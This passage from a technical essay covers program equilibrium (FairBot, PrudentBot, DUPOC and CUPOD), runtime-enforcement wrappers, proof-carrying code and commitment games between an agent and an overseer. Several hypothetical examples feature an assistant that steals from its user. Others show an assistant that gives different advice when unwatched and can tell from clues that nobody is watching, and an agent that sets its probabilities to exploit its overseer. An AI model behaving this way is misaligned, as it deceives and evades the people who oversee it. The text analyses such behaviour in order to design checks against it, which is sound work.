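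PrudentBot's extra check catches programs like CooperateBot. Stated in full, PrudentBot cooperates only if both of these hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

PA+1 consists of the axioms of PA and one more, that PA is consistent.

FairBot shows why the second check needs the stronger system. It defects against DefectBot only because its search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates fails. Proving that FairBot defects therefore requires proving that PA contains no such proof, which is equivalent to proving that PA is consistent. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so it could also prove that DefectBot cooperates only if it were inconsistent, and an inconsistent system proves everything. PA cannot prove its own consistency, but PA+1 has it as an axiom and can finish the proof in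 a couple of lines.

PrudentBot also defects against DefectBot because of a failed search, so if both checks used PA, its copy would fail the second check and PrudentBot would defect against it. With PA+1 the second check succeeds, and PA can verify that it succeeds. The remaining conditions are circular, as before. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot if PA proves that FairBot cooperates, and FairBot cooperates if PA proves that PrudentBot does, so by Löb's theorem both cooperate. Two PrudentBots cooperate for the same reason. PrudentBot is also unexploitable, since it never cooperates without a proof that its opponent does.

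Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot if it doesn't look at how they treat a third program. If such an agent provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates in return, just as CooperateBot does. The agent has the same evidence about each and must treat them alike. A designer who wants PrudentBot's cooperation therefore has to reveal something about how their program treats others.

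Barasz and colleagues had hoped to show that PrudentBot was optimal in some sense, but they found several obstacles. No program does as well as possible against every opponent, because for any program there is an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with all the rest. Restricting the contest to modal agents doesn't help much, because if two modal agents ever act differently towards a modal agent, then some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against programs that defect against DefectBot, as PrudentBot requires its partners to do. Barasz and colleagues also describe a series of ever slower versions of FairBot. They claim, but only sketch a proof, that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will fail to cooperate with the sufficiently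 slow ones. They consider agents like TrollBot unlikely to arise naturally, but they have no formal definition of "natural" that would exclude them.

### Proofs with a length limit

A program that has to act in finite time needs a limit on its search. Critch and colleagues study two such programs, each with a proof budget of k characters:

```
def dupoc(opponent):
    if a proof of at most k characters shows
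            "opponent(dupoc) returns cooperate":
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"

def cupod(opponent):
    if a proof of at most k characters shows
            "opponent(cupod) returns defect":
        return "defect"
    return "cooperate"
```

DUPOC is a bounded version of FairBot and is unexploitable for the same reason. CUPOD cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects, so it never exploits an opponent.

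Suppose each program plays its own copy. CUPOD seems more likely to cooperate than DUPOC. A proof that CUPOD defects would have to show that its copy finds a proof that it defects, and so on, apparently without end. If the search finds nothing, CUPOD cooperates by default. By the same reasoning, DUPOC should defect. A short proof also can't write out what the opponent does step by step. With about 100 printable characters, there are about 100ᵏ strings of length k to try, so a record of the search would be far longer than the budget.

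This reasoning is wrong about both programs when k is large. Critch and colleagues rely on a bounded version of Löb's theorem that Andrew Critch published in 2019. Write □ₙφ for the statement that φ has a proof of at most n characters, and let p[k] be a statement about the number k. Let f be an increasing, computable function that grows faster than the logarithm of k. The theorem is then as follows:

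if ⊢ □_f(k) p[k] → p[k] for all k above some threshold, then ⊢ p[k] for all k above some (possibly higher) threshold.

The condition on f is needed because even writing down the number k takes roughly log k characters.

To apply the theorem to DUPOC, let p[k] be the statement that DUPOC with budget k cooperates with its copy, and let f(k) = k. If p[k] has a proof of at most k characters, DUPOC will find it and cooperate, which makes p[k] true. The proof system can verify this for every k at once, so the theorem's condition holds. The theorem then gives a single proof of fixed length that covers all sufficiently large k. Adapting this proof to a particular k adds little more than the digits of k, so for large enough k the adapted proof fits within the budget. Both programs then find a proof and cooperate.

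The argument also applies to CUPOD if "defect" replaces "cooperate" throughout, so copies of CUPOD find a proof that they will defect, and defect because of it. Very small budgets reverse the outcome, because a proof contains the statement it proves. If the budget is shorter than that statement, the search finds no proof and both programs take their default actions.

| | Small k | Large k |
|---|---|---|
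| **DUPOC against its copy** | both defect | both cooperate |
| **CUPOD against its copy** | both cooperate | both defect |

Only the budget changes between the columns, so it is better inspection that leads two DUPOCs to start cooperating and two CUPODs to stop. The theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value, so it doesn't settle what happens at a particular intermediate budget.

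Critch and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen to institutions. Two companies might cooperate mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict a betrayal. If each would defect once it could predict that the other will, greater openness could create a self-fulfilling prophecy of defection. Critch and colleagues therefore advise institutions to consider changing their default before revealing their inner workings, so that they cooperate when they have evidence that the other party will. Two companies that have made this change could inspect each other and sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. Their policies would make the prediction true even though the statement wouldn't enforce it.

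Critch and colleagues report in a footnote that, over several talks, they asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what DUPOC does when it plays against itself. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% wrongly predicted that the proof search would run out and DUPOC would defect. The poll was informal, so the percentage is only a rough guide, but it suggests that expert intuition is a poor way to predict what such programs will do.

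The result extends to programs that cooperate only with some probability. In a probabilistic version of DUPOC, the program looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. For large k and q of at least 1/2, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 90% when q is 95%.

Trying every string in alphabetical order is too slow to be practical, but the bounded theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. Critch and colleagues point out that if both programs try the proof of their mutual cooperation first, the programs will finish in a fraction of a second. They conjecture that a practical version could run on an ordinary computer, though they expect a trade-off between speed and how much the two programs' code can differ.

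### Cooperation that is too hard to prove

DUPOC rewards legible cooperation, and it defects against a program that does cooperate if the shortest proof of this exceeds its budget. Such programs exist at every budget. The following one is the mirror image of a program that Duclaux and colleagues use in a related argument:

```
def contrary(opponent):
    if a proof of at most k characters shows
            "contrary(opponent) returns cooperate":
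        return "defect"
    return "cooperate"
```

If the search succeeded, the program would defect even though there was a proof that it cooperates. That can't happen in a sound system, so the search always fails and the program cooperates with everyone, which is the same policy as CooperateBot's. But DUPOC with the same budget k defects against `contrary`, because DUPOC looks for a proof of at most k characters that `contrary` cooperates with it, and no such proof exists.

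For large k, DUPOC cooperates with the one-line CooperateBot. A designer who replaced CooperateBot with `contrary` would leave every output unchanged, but their payoff against DUPOC would fall from 2 to −1. An output-preserving rewrite can therefore change how other programs treat an agent, even when those programs look only for facts about its behaviour. FairBot would treat the two programs alike, because PA can prove them equivalent if long enough proofs are allowed. The grounded program would too, because it only runs its opponent. DUPOC treats them differently because its choice depends on the length of proofs.

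Designers can also rewrite a program that already cooperates but is too complicated for DUPOC to analyse. If the new version has a short proof that it cooperates, DUPOC will cooperate with it, even though the program's behaviour hasn't changed. A DUPOC with a much larger budget would not need the rewrite to find the proof that `contrary` cooperates.

DUPOC may mistakenly defect against a cooperator, but it never cooperates with a defector. In a single encounter with `contrary`, this error even benefits DUPOC's designer, who gets 3. Critch and colleagues are more interested in DUPOC's effect on a population. A DUPOC with a large enough budget cooperates with any program that always rewards legible cooperation, so its presence favours programs that are easy to read and programs that reward others for being easy to read. They leave open when a population containing DUPOCs will evolve to consist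 only of programs that reward legible cooperation.

### A machine-checked version of the theory

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DUPOC plays CUPOD with large k, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, but they couldn't prove it. The two programs look like mirror images, which would suggest that they take opposite actions, but a proof system might not treat the words "cooperate" and "defect" symmetrically. A proof about one action might therefore be longer than the corresponding proof about the other.

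In a preprint, Duclaux and colleagues settle the question by designing a proof system, S, in which the symmetry is exact. S is PA with names for the two actions and an axiom that one name stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. A proof's length is the number of symbols in it. Swapping the two names throughout any proof gives another valid proof of the same length.

CUPOD is DUPOC with the actions swapped. Swapping the actions throughout a match between them gives the same match with the players' positions exchanged, so the two must take opposite actions. DUPOC is unexploitable, so it can't be the one that cooperates. DUPOC therefore defects and CUPOD cooperates for every k, not only large ones. The proof relies on the symmetry built into S, so it doesn't automatically carry over to systems without that symmetry.

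Duclaux and colleagues formalised this and their other results in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a small program, the kernel, can check step by step. The code runs to about 159,000 lines and took about two months to develop. The researchers designed the definitions and the statements to prove, while language-model agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code, including most of the proofs. The kernel rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it, so the use of AI matters less here than it would in ordinary mathematical writing. But the kernel cannot check whether the definitions describe the intended game, so readers have to examine ten definitions themselves. They also have to trust Lean and the library of logic that the project builds on.

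About 96,000 of the lines prove a single supporting result, that S can verify its own proofs with a limit on the length of the verification. Critch and colleagues had assumed that this length grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, and show that it is enough for the bounded form of Löb's theorem.

They also correct an error by Critch and colleagues, who describe a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and say that it cooperates with CooperateBot. In formal logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a proof that the program defects would also prove the "if" statement and make the program defect. By Löb's theorem, the program therefore defects against everyone once k is large enough.

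### The cost of proving that a search failed

Duclaux and colleagues worked out what happens in 69 of the 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program paired with a copy of itself. The outcomes of the other nine depend on an open question about the length of proofs.

The difficulty arises when one program's action depends on another program's search having failed. For example, a program might cooperate with everyone except CUPOD, which it identifies by searching for a proof that the opponent's text is exactly CUPOD's. When it meets DUPOC, that search fails, so it cooperates. To cooperate in return, DUPOC would need a proof, within the same budget k, that the search failed. If the proof fits, both programs cooperate. Otherwise, DUPOC defects against a program that cooperates.

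Proving that a search failed can require a proof longer than the search's own limit, as `contrary` shows. It searches for a proof of at most k characters that it cooperates, and this search fails at every k. Any proof that the search fails and that `contrary` therefore cooperates must be longer than k characters, because otherwise the search would have found it.

How much more is needed in the nine open cases is related to the length of consistency proofs. For each number n, S can prove that no proof in S of n symbols or fewer leads to a contradiction. The length of S's proof of this statement must grow at least as fast as some positive power of n, but logicians don't know whether a length of about n is enough. Showing that the program's search succeeds in any of the nine cases would also show that a length of about n is enough.

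PrudentBot has the same problem. Barasz and colleagues wrote that all their agents have bounded versions, and that all their theorems hold for these with the right parameters. Critch and colleagues weren't sure that known results in logic were enough to establish this. In Duclaux and colleagues' version, PrudentBot uses the same budget for both checks, and whether it cooperates with its copy is another open question. The unbounded PrudentBot could use PA+1 to prove that a search had failed. A bounded program can only increase its budget, and it isn't known how large an increase is enough. PrudentBot might still cooperate with its copy under other budgets, but this doesn't follow as directly as it does for DUPOC.

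### Equilibria in a library of eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues computed the equilibria of a game in which designers choose from eight programs and each program can read its opponent in full. They also study partial information. The eight are CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC, CUPOD and four programs that run the opponent against fixed test programs. For example, TitForTatBot runs its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the result. The payoffs are the 2, 0, 3 and −1 used here, and designers may randomise over programs.

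The equilibria fall into three groups. In the first, both programs always cooperate and each designer gets 2. The second contains a single symmetric equilibrium, in which both programs cooperate with probability 11/18 and each designer averages 1.5. In the third, both programs always defect and each designer gets 0.

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each designer chooses DUPOC with probability at least 1/9. Suppose a designer chooses CooperateBot with probability c and DUPOC otherwise. An opponent who switches to DefectBot gets 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against DUPOC, for an average of 3c. The opponent gains by switching if c is above 2/3, so the designer must choose DUPOC at least a third of the time. Including TitForTatBot, which also defects against DefectBot, lowers this requirement but does not remove it, because another program in the library exploits TitForTatBot.

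CUPOD appears in none of the equilibria. A designer who knows that the opponent will submit CUPOD can submit DUPOC and get 3, leaving CUPOD's designer with −1. Two readable copies of CUPOD also defect against each other at large k, so a designer has little reason to choose CUPOD once others can read it well.

Duclaux and colleagues then simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. All 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation. In 955 of them, CooperateBot, DUPOC and TitForTatBot survived together, because nothing distinguishes the three once the exploiters are gone. The share of populations reaching full cooperation fell to 97.5% when the researchers added two programs, one that cooperates with everyone except DUPOC and one that cooperates with everyone except CUPOD. The main results also assume that DUPOC's search fails in two pairings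 from the original library that are among the open cases. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% of populations reached full cooperation.

These results apply only to the eight programs. DUPOC is indispensable partly because the library leaves out other programs that can sustain cooperation, such as the exact-match program and the grounded program. When Duclaux and colleagues added a second proof-based program, which cooperates if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", it survived alongside DUPOC in every population.

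## Rewriting or wrapping a policy so that it can be checked

FairBot and DUPOC have to work with an opponent's text as written, but a designer who wants to be trusted can change the text before others check it. Bobble, for example, could look for a version of its assistant that gives the same outputs and that Alice can check.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Alice would most like a checker that reads any program and correctly reports whether the program ever steals. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that no such checker exists. He showed that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

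A single case shows why. Take any program P and any input x, and use them to write the following program, whose own input is a whole number n:

```
def disguised(n):
    run P on x for n steps
    if P has stopped:
        return "defect"
    return "cooperate"
```

This program defects on some n if P eventually stops on x, and never defects if P runs forever. A checker that could always determine whether a program ever defects could therefore determine whether any program stops on any input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. Limiting the checker to programs that always produce an answer doesn't help, because `disguised` produces one for every n. Rice proved the general result for such programs too.

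The theorem rules out any single method that works for all programs, but Rice noted that there are still special methods for particular ones. A checker may also err on the side of caution. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) gives the example of a checker that should accept only programs that eventually stop. If it accepts only those that stop within 100 steps, it never accepts a program that runs forever, but it rejects programs that take longer to stop.

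The 100-step rule is decidable because a program can read at most 100 symbols of input in 100 steps, so the checker can try every possible string of that length. If there are two symbols, that makes 2¹⁰⁰ strings, and a machine that tried a trillion a second would need about 40 billion years. The same machine could try every string of 40 symbols in about a second. Exhaustive checking is therefore practical for an agent that observes a few dozen yes-or-no facts, but not for one that reads emails.

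### The wrapper

Bobble can avoid the question of whether its assistant obeys a rule by building a new program that obeys the rule whatever the assistant does:

```
def wrapped(observation):
    action = run original(observation) for at most T seconds
    if action arrived and complies(observation, action):
        return action
    return default(observation)
```

The wrapper needs a test, `complies`, that always gives a correct answer in a reasonable time, and a default action that always complies. The original policy must also run in a sandbox so that it can't send a payment by another route or tamper with the wrapper.

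The proof that the wrapped program obeys the rule has two cases, one for each `return` statement. Any action returned by the first has passed the test, and the second returns the default, which complies by assumption. The program always reaches one of the two, because the original has a time limit and the test always finishes. The rule therefore holds for every input. The proof uses no facts about the original, which could be a million lines of tangled code or a neural network. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because Alice has proved something only about the new program.

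Whenever the original program produces a complying action in time, the wrapped program returns that action. If the original does so on every input, wrapping it preserves its outputs. This also holds for an original that randomises, provided that every action it might draw complies, because the wrapper then leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Suppose Alice's rule is that the assistant may only buy investments in her name, for at most $5,000 per order. The default is to do nothing and the time limit is ten seconds.

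| Original's order | Time taken | Wrapped program's order |
|---|---|---|
| Buy $2,000 of an index fund | 1 second | Buy $2,000 of an index fund |
| Buy $4,000 of bonds | 12 seconds | Do nothing |
| Send the whole balance to Bobble | 1 second | Do nothing |

In the second row, the wrapper changes the behaviour of an assistant whose only fault was taking too long. Bobble can make this rarer by raising the time limit, but Alice then has to wait longer for an answer when the assistant gets stuck.

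The wrapper guarantees only that the assistant follows the rule. An assistant that never breaks this rule could still turn Alice's $100,000 into worthless shares with 20 orders of $5,000 each. A stricter rule prevents more harm but leaves fewer decisions to the original policy. If the rule permits only one action, the original has no influence. For example, suppose the rule is "always cooperate" and we wrap `contrary`, the program whose cooperation was too hard for DUPOC to prove. The wrapped program has the same outputs as before and a short proof that it cooperates, but those outputs no longer depend on `contrary`, so it is just CooperateBot with extra code.

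Alice still doesn't learn whether the wrapper ever intervenes. To find out, she would have to know whether the original ever breaks the rule or runs out of time. An honest assistant and a thieving one both pass her check, because it doesn't cover what is inside the wrapper. She could in principle try every input, since the time limit also restricts how much the original can read, but a computer can read far more than 100 symbols in ten seconds, which leaves too many inputs to try in practice. A log of interventions would help her only with inputs that have already come up.

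This may not bother Alice if the rule covers everything she cares about. But Bobble wanted to keep its assistant's behaviour, and Alice's proof doesn't show that the behaviour is unchanged. The proof also gives her no reason to trust the assistant with anything outside the rule.

### Soundness and transparency

Computer scientists study such wrappers under the name of runtime enforcement. A monitor watches a program as it runs and intervenes when the program is about to break a rule. (They usually call the rule a "security policy", which is not a policy in the sense used here.)

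*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyses monitors that can only halt the program. One example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only needs to remember whether the program has read a file, and if it has, the monitor halts it the next time it tries to send. Similarly, a monitor that kept a running total of the assistant's orders could stop it from spending all of Alice's money in small amounts.

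Schneider showed that these monitors can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a rule that, if broken, is broken at a definite step and can't be repaired afterwards. "Answer every request within 60 seconds" is a safety property, but "answer every request eventually" is not, because however long a client has waited, the answer may still come.

Monitors can do more if they can edit the program's actions. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, studied monitors that suppress actions or insert new ones, and set two requirements for them:

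- Soundness: everything the outside world observes must obey the rule.
- Transparency: if a run of the program already obeys the rule, the monitor must preserve its meaning.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a monitor that blocks everything is sound if doing nothing is allowed. Bobble also needs transparency. How strict transparency is depends on what counts as the same meaning. A strict version requires the monitor to pass on each valid action before it checks the next, which matters when a delay would change the program's behaviour. A looser version accepts any equivalent sequence of actions, so a monitor may drop a second command to close a file that is already closed. The wrapper above is sound for every original and, apart from the delay its check adds, transparent for originals that respond in time.

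Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) later proved that editing lets monitors enforce some rules that are not safety properties. Suppose every payment must come with a receipt, and the assistant sends the payment first. The rule is then broken until the assistant issues the receipt. A monitor that can only halt the program would have to forbid the payment, since the receipt might never come. A monitor that can suppress and insert actions can hold the payment back until the assistant issues the receipt, then release both.

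Transparency doesn't limit how a monitor may change runs that break the rule. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) credits Bielova and colleagues with observing that soundness and transparency don't determine how far a monitor should change an invalid run. After an attempted theft, the wrapper could skip one order or shut the assistant down permanently, and both would be sound and transparent.

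Monitors cannot enforce some rules because they have no acceptable way to intervene. Hamlen and colleagues point out that a monitor that can only halt a program cannot enforce a rule that the program must never halt. Similarly, "do nothing" is a poor default if Alice's rule says that the assistant must pay her tax bill by Friday.

In other cases the monitor detects the problem too late. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends a resource to one program at a time and cannot take it back. A program signals that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another program, and then the first one uses it again. The monitor detects this violation, but by then two programs have the resource. To prevent it, the monitor would have to determine, when the first program signals, whether that program will ever use the resource again, which is undecidable in general.

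### Rules that compare two situations

Suppose Alice wants her assistant to give the same advice whether or not she is watching, but it recommends a cheap index fund when she watches and a fund that Bobble runs when she doesn't. Both funds are on her approved list, so she can't find the fault by checking either recommendation alone, only by comparing the two.

Schneider makes this point about information flow, meaning what an observer can infer about one quantity from another. Whether a program's output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different. A single run doesn't contain that information, so a monitor that observes only the current run cannot precisely enforce a rule against revealing secrets. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on all messages after the program reads a secret file, but this also blocks harmless messages.

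A wrapper that can run the original in both situations has the missing information:

```
def compared(observation, watched):
    a = run original(observation, True) for at most T seconds
    b = run original(observation, False) for at most T seconds
    if both arrived and a == b:
        return a
    return default(observation)
```

The value of `watched` that the wrapper receives never affects the result, so the wrapped program provably acts the same whether or not it is watched. If the original program already acted the same in both situations and answers in time, wrapping it doesn't change its outputs. The wrapper needs two runs per decision, and a rule that compared a thousand possible clients would need a thousand runs. The runs must also start from the same memory and use the same random numbers, or an honest assistant might give two different answers by chance.

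The check takes less computation if the wrapper controls what the original can observe. Hamlen and colleagues consider a rule that a program must behave exactly as it would if a certain secret file did not exist. They rewrite the program so that the file never appears when the program lists the directory, which avoids having to compare two runs. The rewrite stops a program from reacting to the file but doesn't change the behaviour of one that would have ignored it. Alice's version would always run `original(observation, True)`, so that the assistant acts as it would with her watching.

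Hiding the difference takes only one run, but Alice never finds out whether the assistant would have treated the two situations differently. Running the assistant on both lets her check this for each decision. Running both is also useful when neither situation is an acceptable stand-in for the other. For example, if an assistant must treat men and women alike, Alice may not want it to treat everyone as a man.

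Both methods assume that the wrapper controls every clue to the situation. If the assistant can work out from the time of day or the wording of a request that Alice is away, changing `watched` achieves nothing. Hamlen and colleagues note that two runs can be equivalent overall without matching step by step, so a monitor that had to approve each step might wait forever for one run to catch up with the other. The wrapper above avoids this by comparing only finished decisions and using the default when a decision misses the time limit.

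Hamlen and colleagues prove that even rewriting cannot enforce some rules, such as the rule that a program must stop on at least one input. The rewriter would have to add a stopping case to programs that have none, without changing those that already have one, and it cannot distinguish the two kinds.

### Letting the producer supply the proof

A wrapper runs its check every time the agent acts. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) introduced proof-carrying code, which lets an operating system safely run programs from strangers after checking each one only once. The system publishes a safety rule, the producer sends a program with a formal proof that it obeys the rule, and the system checks the proof before running the program.

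Necula and Lee attached safety proofs to packet filters, small programs that decide which network messages to let through. Checking each proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and after that the filters ran with no safety checks. They were faster than filters made with three established methods. The main difficulty was generating the proofs.

Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, works through a program that adds up the numbers in a list. The safety rule is that it may read only valid memory addresses and must return a whole number. Testing cannot establish this for every list, because lists can have any length. The producer therefore supplies a loop invariant, a statement that is true each time the program goes round its loop. Here it says that one storage location holds a valid list and another holds a whole number. The proof then has to show that:

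1. the invariant is true when the loop starts
2. if it is true before a pass through the loop, it is true after that pass
3. if it is true when the loop ends, the result is a whole number.

This short proof, together with a check that every read within the loop is safe, covers lists of every length. The receiver computes from the code and the invariant which statement needs a proof, so the producer cannot substitute an easier one. If someone tampers with the code or the proof, the check usually fails. If it still succeeds, the altered program is also safe, although it may no longer add up the list. The receiver needs to trust only its own proof checker and safety rule, not the producer.

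If Bobble can prove that its assistant always obeys Alice's rule, it can send her the assistant unchanged. Alice then learns something about the original assistant, which she wouldn't if it were wrapped. Rice's theorem still implies that no method will find such proofs for all programs, but now Bobble has to find the proof, whereas DUPOC has to find its own. Bobble wrote the program, so it has the best chance of knowing why it works. If Bobble can't find a proof for the original, it can send the wrapped version, for which the proof is easy.

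### Replacing the policy with a simpler one

Necula's proof depends on an invariant that a programmer can state. Few neural networks have such an invariant, so some researchers replace the network with a simpler policy that they can check. They work mostly with reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to earn a reward. They record what the trained network does in many situations and fit a decision tree to the records. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the situation, such as whether an obstacle is less than two metres away, and the results determine the action.

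The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of recorded situations in which the replacement chooses the same action as the network. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) reports fidelity of 98.2% for teams of three agents, 97.9% for teams of five and 96.8% for teams of seven. Automated verification of the trees took 52 minutes for five agents and 3 hours 46 minutes for seven, even though the method examines agents in pairs to avoid modelling the whole team at once.

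A fidelity of 97.9% is high, but the tree still departs from the network about twice in every 100 decisions. If these departures were independent, the two would agree on 100 decisions in a row only about 12% of the time. The proof applies only to the tree, so the designer has to choose between deploying the tree, which changes the behaviour, and deploying the network, which keeps the behaviour but has no proof. The tree is also weak evidence about the network, because the network might steal only in situations that nobody recorded.

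Fidelity also depends on which situations the researchers recorded. *ReShap* (2026) compares trees and two kinds of statistical model as replacements for game-playing networks. For one training method, the recorded play from two of the games contained only one distinct action. A replacement that always took that action would have perfect fidelity on that record.

A replacement policy can act differently from the original without performing worse. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) tested replacements for neural networks that play the video games Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner. In Ms. Pac-Man, a statistical model agreed with the network on 82.9% of actions but played badly. In Road Runner, a decision tree agreed with its network on only 54.7% of actions but played slightly better. For another Road Runner network, every replacement did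 worse than the original. A designer can't tell from fidelity how much performance will be lost, because a few wrong moves at critical moments can lose a game, while many other differences may be harmless.

A tree can also be too large for a person to follow. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, simplify trees one edit at a time. After each edit, they run the policy again and keep the edit only if a statistical test indicates that performance hasn't fallen by more than a set margin. Because the test measures only performance, an edit can change many of the policy's actions and still pass.

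A designer can combine a verified tree with the wrapper by using the tree as the default. The wrapped program then returns the network's action if it complies with the rule and arrives in time, and the tree's action otherwise. If the designer has proved that the tree obeys the rule on every input, the wrapped program does too. The tree's lower fidelity matters only when the wrapper intervenes, and a tree trained for the task will usually be a better substitute than doing nothing.

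## When disclosure changes the optimal policy

Bobble may be able to use a wrapper or a proof to show Alice what its assistant will do without changing any outputs. But Bobble may no longer want those outputs once Alice can read the policy.

### The commitment game

Kovařík and colleagues describe a small game in which the agent's best policy changes as soon as the overseer can see it. The overseer picks U or D, and the agent picks L or R. The overseer's payoff comes first:

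| | Agent picks L | Agent picks R |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer picks U** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Overseer picks D** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The agent always does better when the overseer picks U, so U is a bit like leaving the agent alone and D like restraining it. The overseer prefers to restrain an agent that picks L and leave alone one that picks R.

If the overseer sees nothing, the agent picks L, which gives it 3 instead of 2 if the overseer picks U, and 1 instead of 0 if the overseer picks D. The overseer can work this out, so it picks D. The agent gets 1 and the overseer gets 2.

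Now suppose the overseer sees the agent's action before responding. The overseer still responds to L with D, which gives the agent 1. But it responds to R with U, because after R it gets 1 from U and 0 from D. The agent therefore switches to R and gets 2, while the overseer's payoff falls to 1.

The agent does better still if the overseer can read its probabilities but can't see which action they produce. Let p be the probability of L. The overseer expects 1 − p from U and 2p from D, so it is willing to pick U if p is at most 1/3. Against U, the agent expects 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, so it does best with the highest p at which the overseer will still pick U. At p = 1/3 the agent gets 7/3 and the overseer gets 2/3. The overseer is then indifferent between U and D, so these figures assume that it picks U. If it would pick D instead, the agent can lower p to 0.33 and get 2.33.

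| What the overseer sees | Agent's best policy | Agent's payoff | Overseer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | L | 1 | 2 |
| The action | R | 2 | 1 |
| The probabilities | L with probability 1/3 | 7/3 | 2/3 |

The mixed policy works only while the random draw stays hidden. If the overseer could see the draw, it would pick D after L and U after R, and the agent would average 5/3, less than it gets from always picking R.

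Learning more hurts the overseer because it can't commit to ignoring what it learns. If it could commit to picking D whatever it read, the agent would go back to L and the overseer would get 2 again. But once the overseer has seen R, it would get 1 less by picking D. Kovařík and colleagues conclude that this overseer would prefer not to be able to simulate the agent. Alice and Bobble, by contrast, both gain if Alice can see whether the assistant will cooperate. But if she could see only the probability that it will cooperate, Bobble would do best with an assistant that cooperates just over 80% of the time, which would leave Alice barely better off than if she walked away.

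### What a commitment is worth

The agent that discloses its policy is the leader, and the overseer is the follower, in what economists call a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg's work of 1934. In the standard example, a firm that fixes its output before its rival does earns more than it would if both chose at the same time. The leader must be unable to go back on its commitment, as Conitzer explains in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2016).

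An announcement alone isn't enough. Suppose the agent in the commitment game announces that it will pick R, and the overseer believes it and picks U. The agent can then pick L and get 3 instead of 2. The overseer can foresee this, so it ignores the announcement. A verified program solves the problem if the program the overseer has read is the one that will run.

In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (2010), von Stengel and Zamir proved that a leader who commits to a well-chosen mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the same game without commitment. Conitzer argues briefly that if the leader commits to its strategy from any Nash equilibrium, every action the follower used in that equilibrium is still a best response, and at least one of those actions gives the leader at least its average equilibrium payoff. So if the follower breaks ties in the leader's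 favour, the leader loses nothing by committing, and may be able to find a better commitment. If the follower breaks ties some other way, the leader's payoff can fall anywhere in a range, but von Stengel and Zamir show that this range still compares well with the range of Nash payoffs.

Commitment is also at least as good for the leader as a correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by disobeying. The leader can find the recommendation to the follower for which the leader's average payoff is highest, then commit to the mixture of actions the mediator would recommend to the leader alongside it.

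These guarantees don't hold for a leader who can commit only to a single action. A player who commits to Rock in Rock-Paper-Scissors will lose every round, while one who commits to choosing each option with probability one third will do as well as before.

The same reasoning applies to a designer who discloses a policy and keeps it. In the commitment game, an agent that reveals it will pick L still gets 1, because the overseer already expected L. Disclosing an equilibrium policy doesn't lower the agent's payoff, apart from ties, as long as the random draws stay private. Disclosure does lower it if the overseer was wrong about the policy, as Alice would be if she trusted a thieving assistant. If the overseer's beliefs were already correct, the agent changes its policy because it can now influence the overseer's response.

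Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 how to compute the best commitment. For each action the follower might take, the leader finds its best mixed strategy among those that make that action a best response, then chooses the best of these strategies. The commitment game needs two such calculations. To induce D, the agent must set p to at least 1/3, for a payoff of p, which is at most 1. To induce U, it must set p to at most 1/3, for a payoff of up to 7/3. Each calculation is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly, whereas nobody knows a fast method for finding a Nash equilibrium in every two-player game. Disclosure can therefore make the designer's problem easier to solve, even though it changes the solution.

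### When the same policy stays optimal

An agent with policy π gets payoff a(π, r) when the overseer responds with r, and the overseer's best response to π is r(π). If the overseer can't see the policy, the agent takes r as given and chooses π to maximise a(π, r). If the overseer can see it, the agent maximises a(π, r(π)). These two problems can have different solutions because changing the policy can change the response only if the overseer sees the change.

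If the overseer's response r(π) is the same for every policy π, disclosure doesn't change the agent's optimal policy. This is true of an overseer who keeps records but has no power to act on them. It is also true of a self-interested overseer in the Prisoner's Dilemma who reads the agent's policy before choosing an action. Defecting is the overseer's best response to every policy, so the agent has no reason to stop defecting. FairBot's response does depend on the policy, because its designer has committed to a rule that rewards cooperation.

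**Both sides share the same payoffs and already play the best joint plan.** Suppose no pair of policy and response gives a higher shared payoff than π and r. If the agent discloses π, the overseer's best response achieves this payoff. Disclosing any other policy can't lead to a higher payoff, so the agent has no reason to change.

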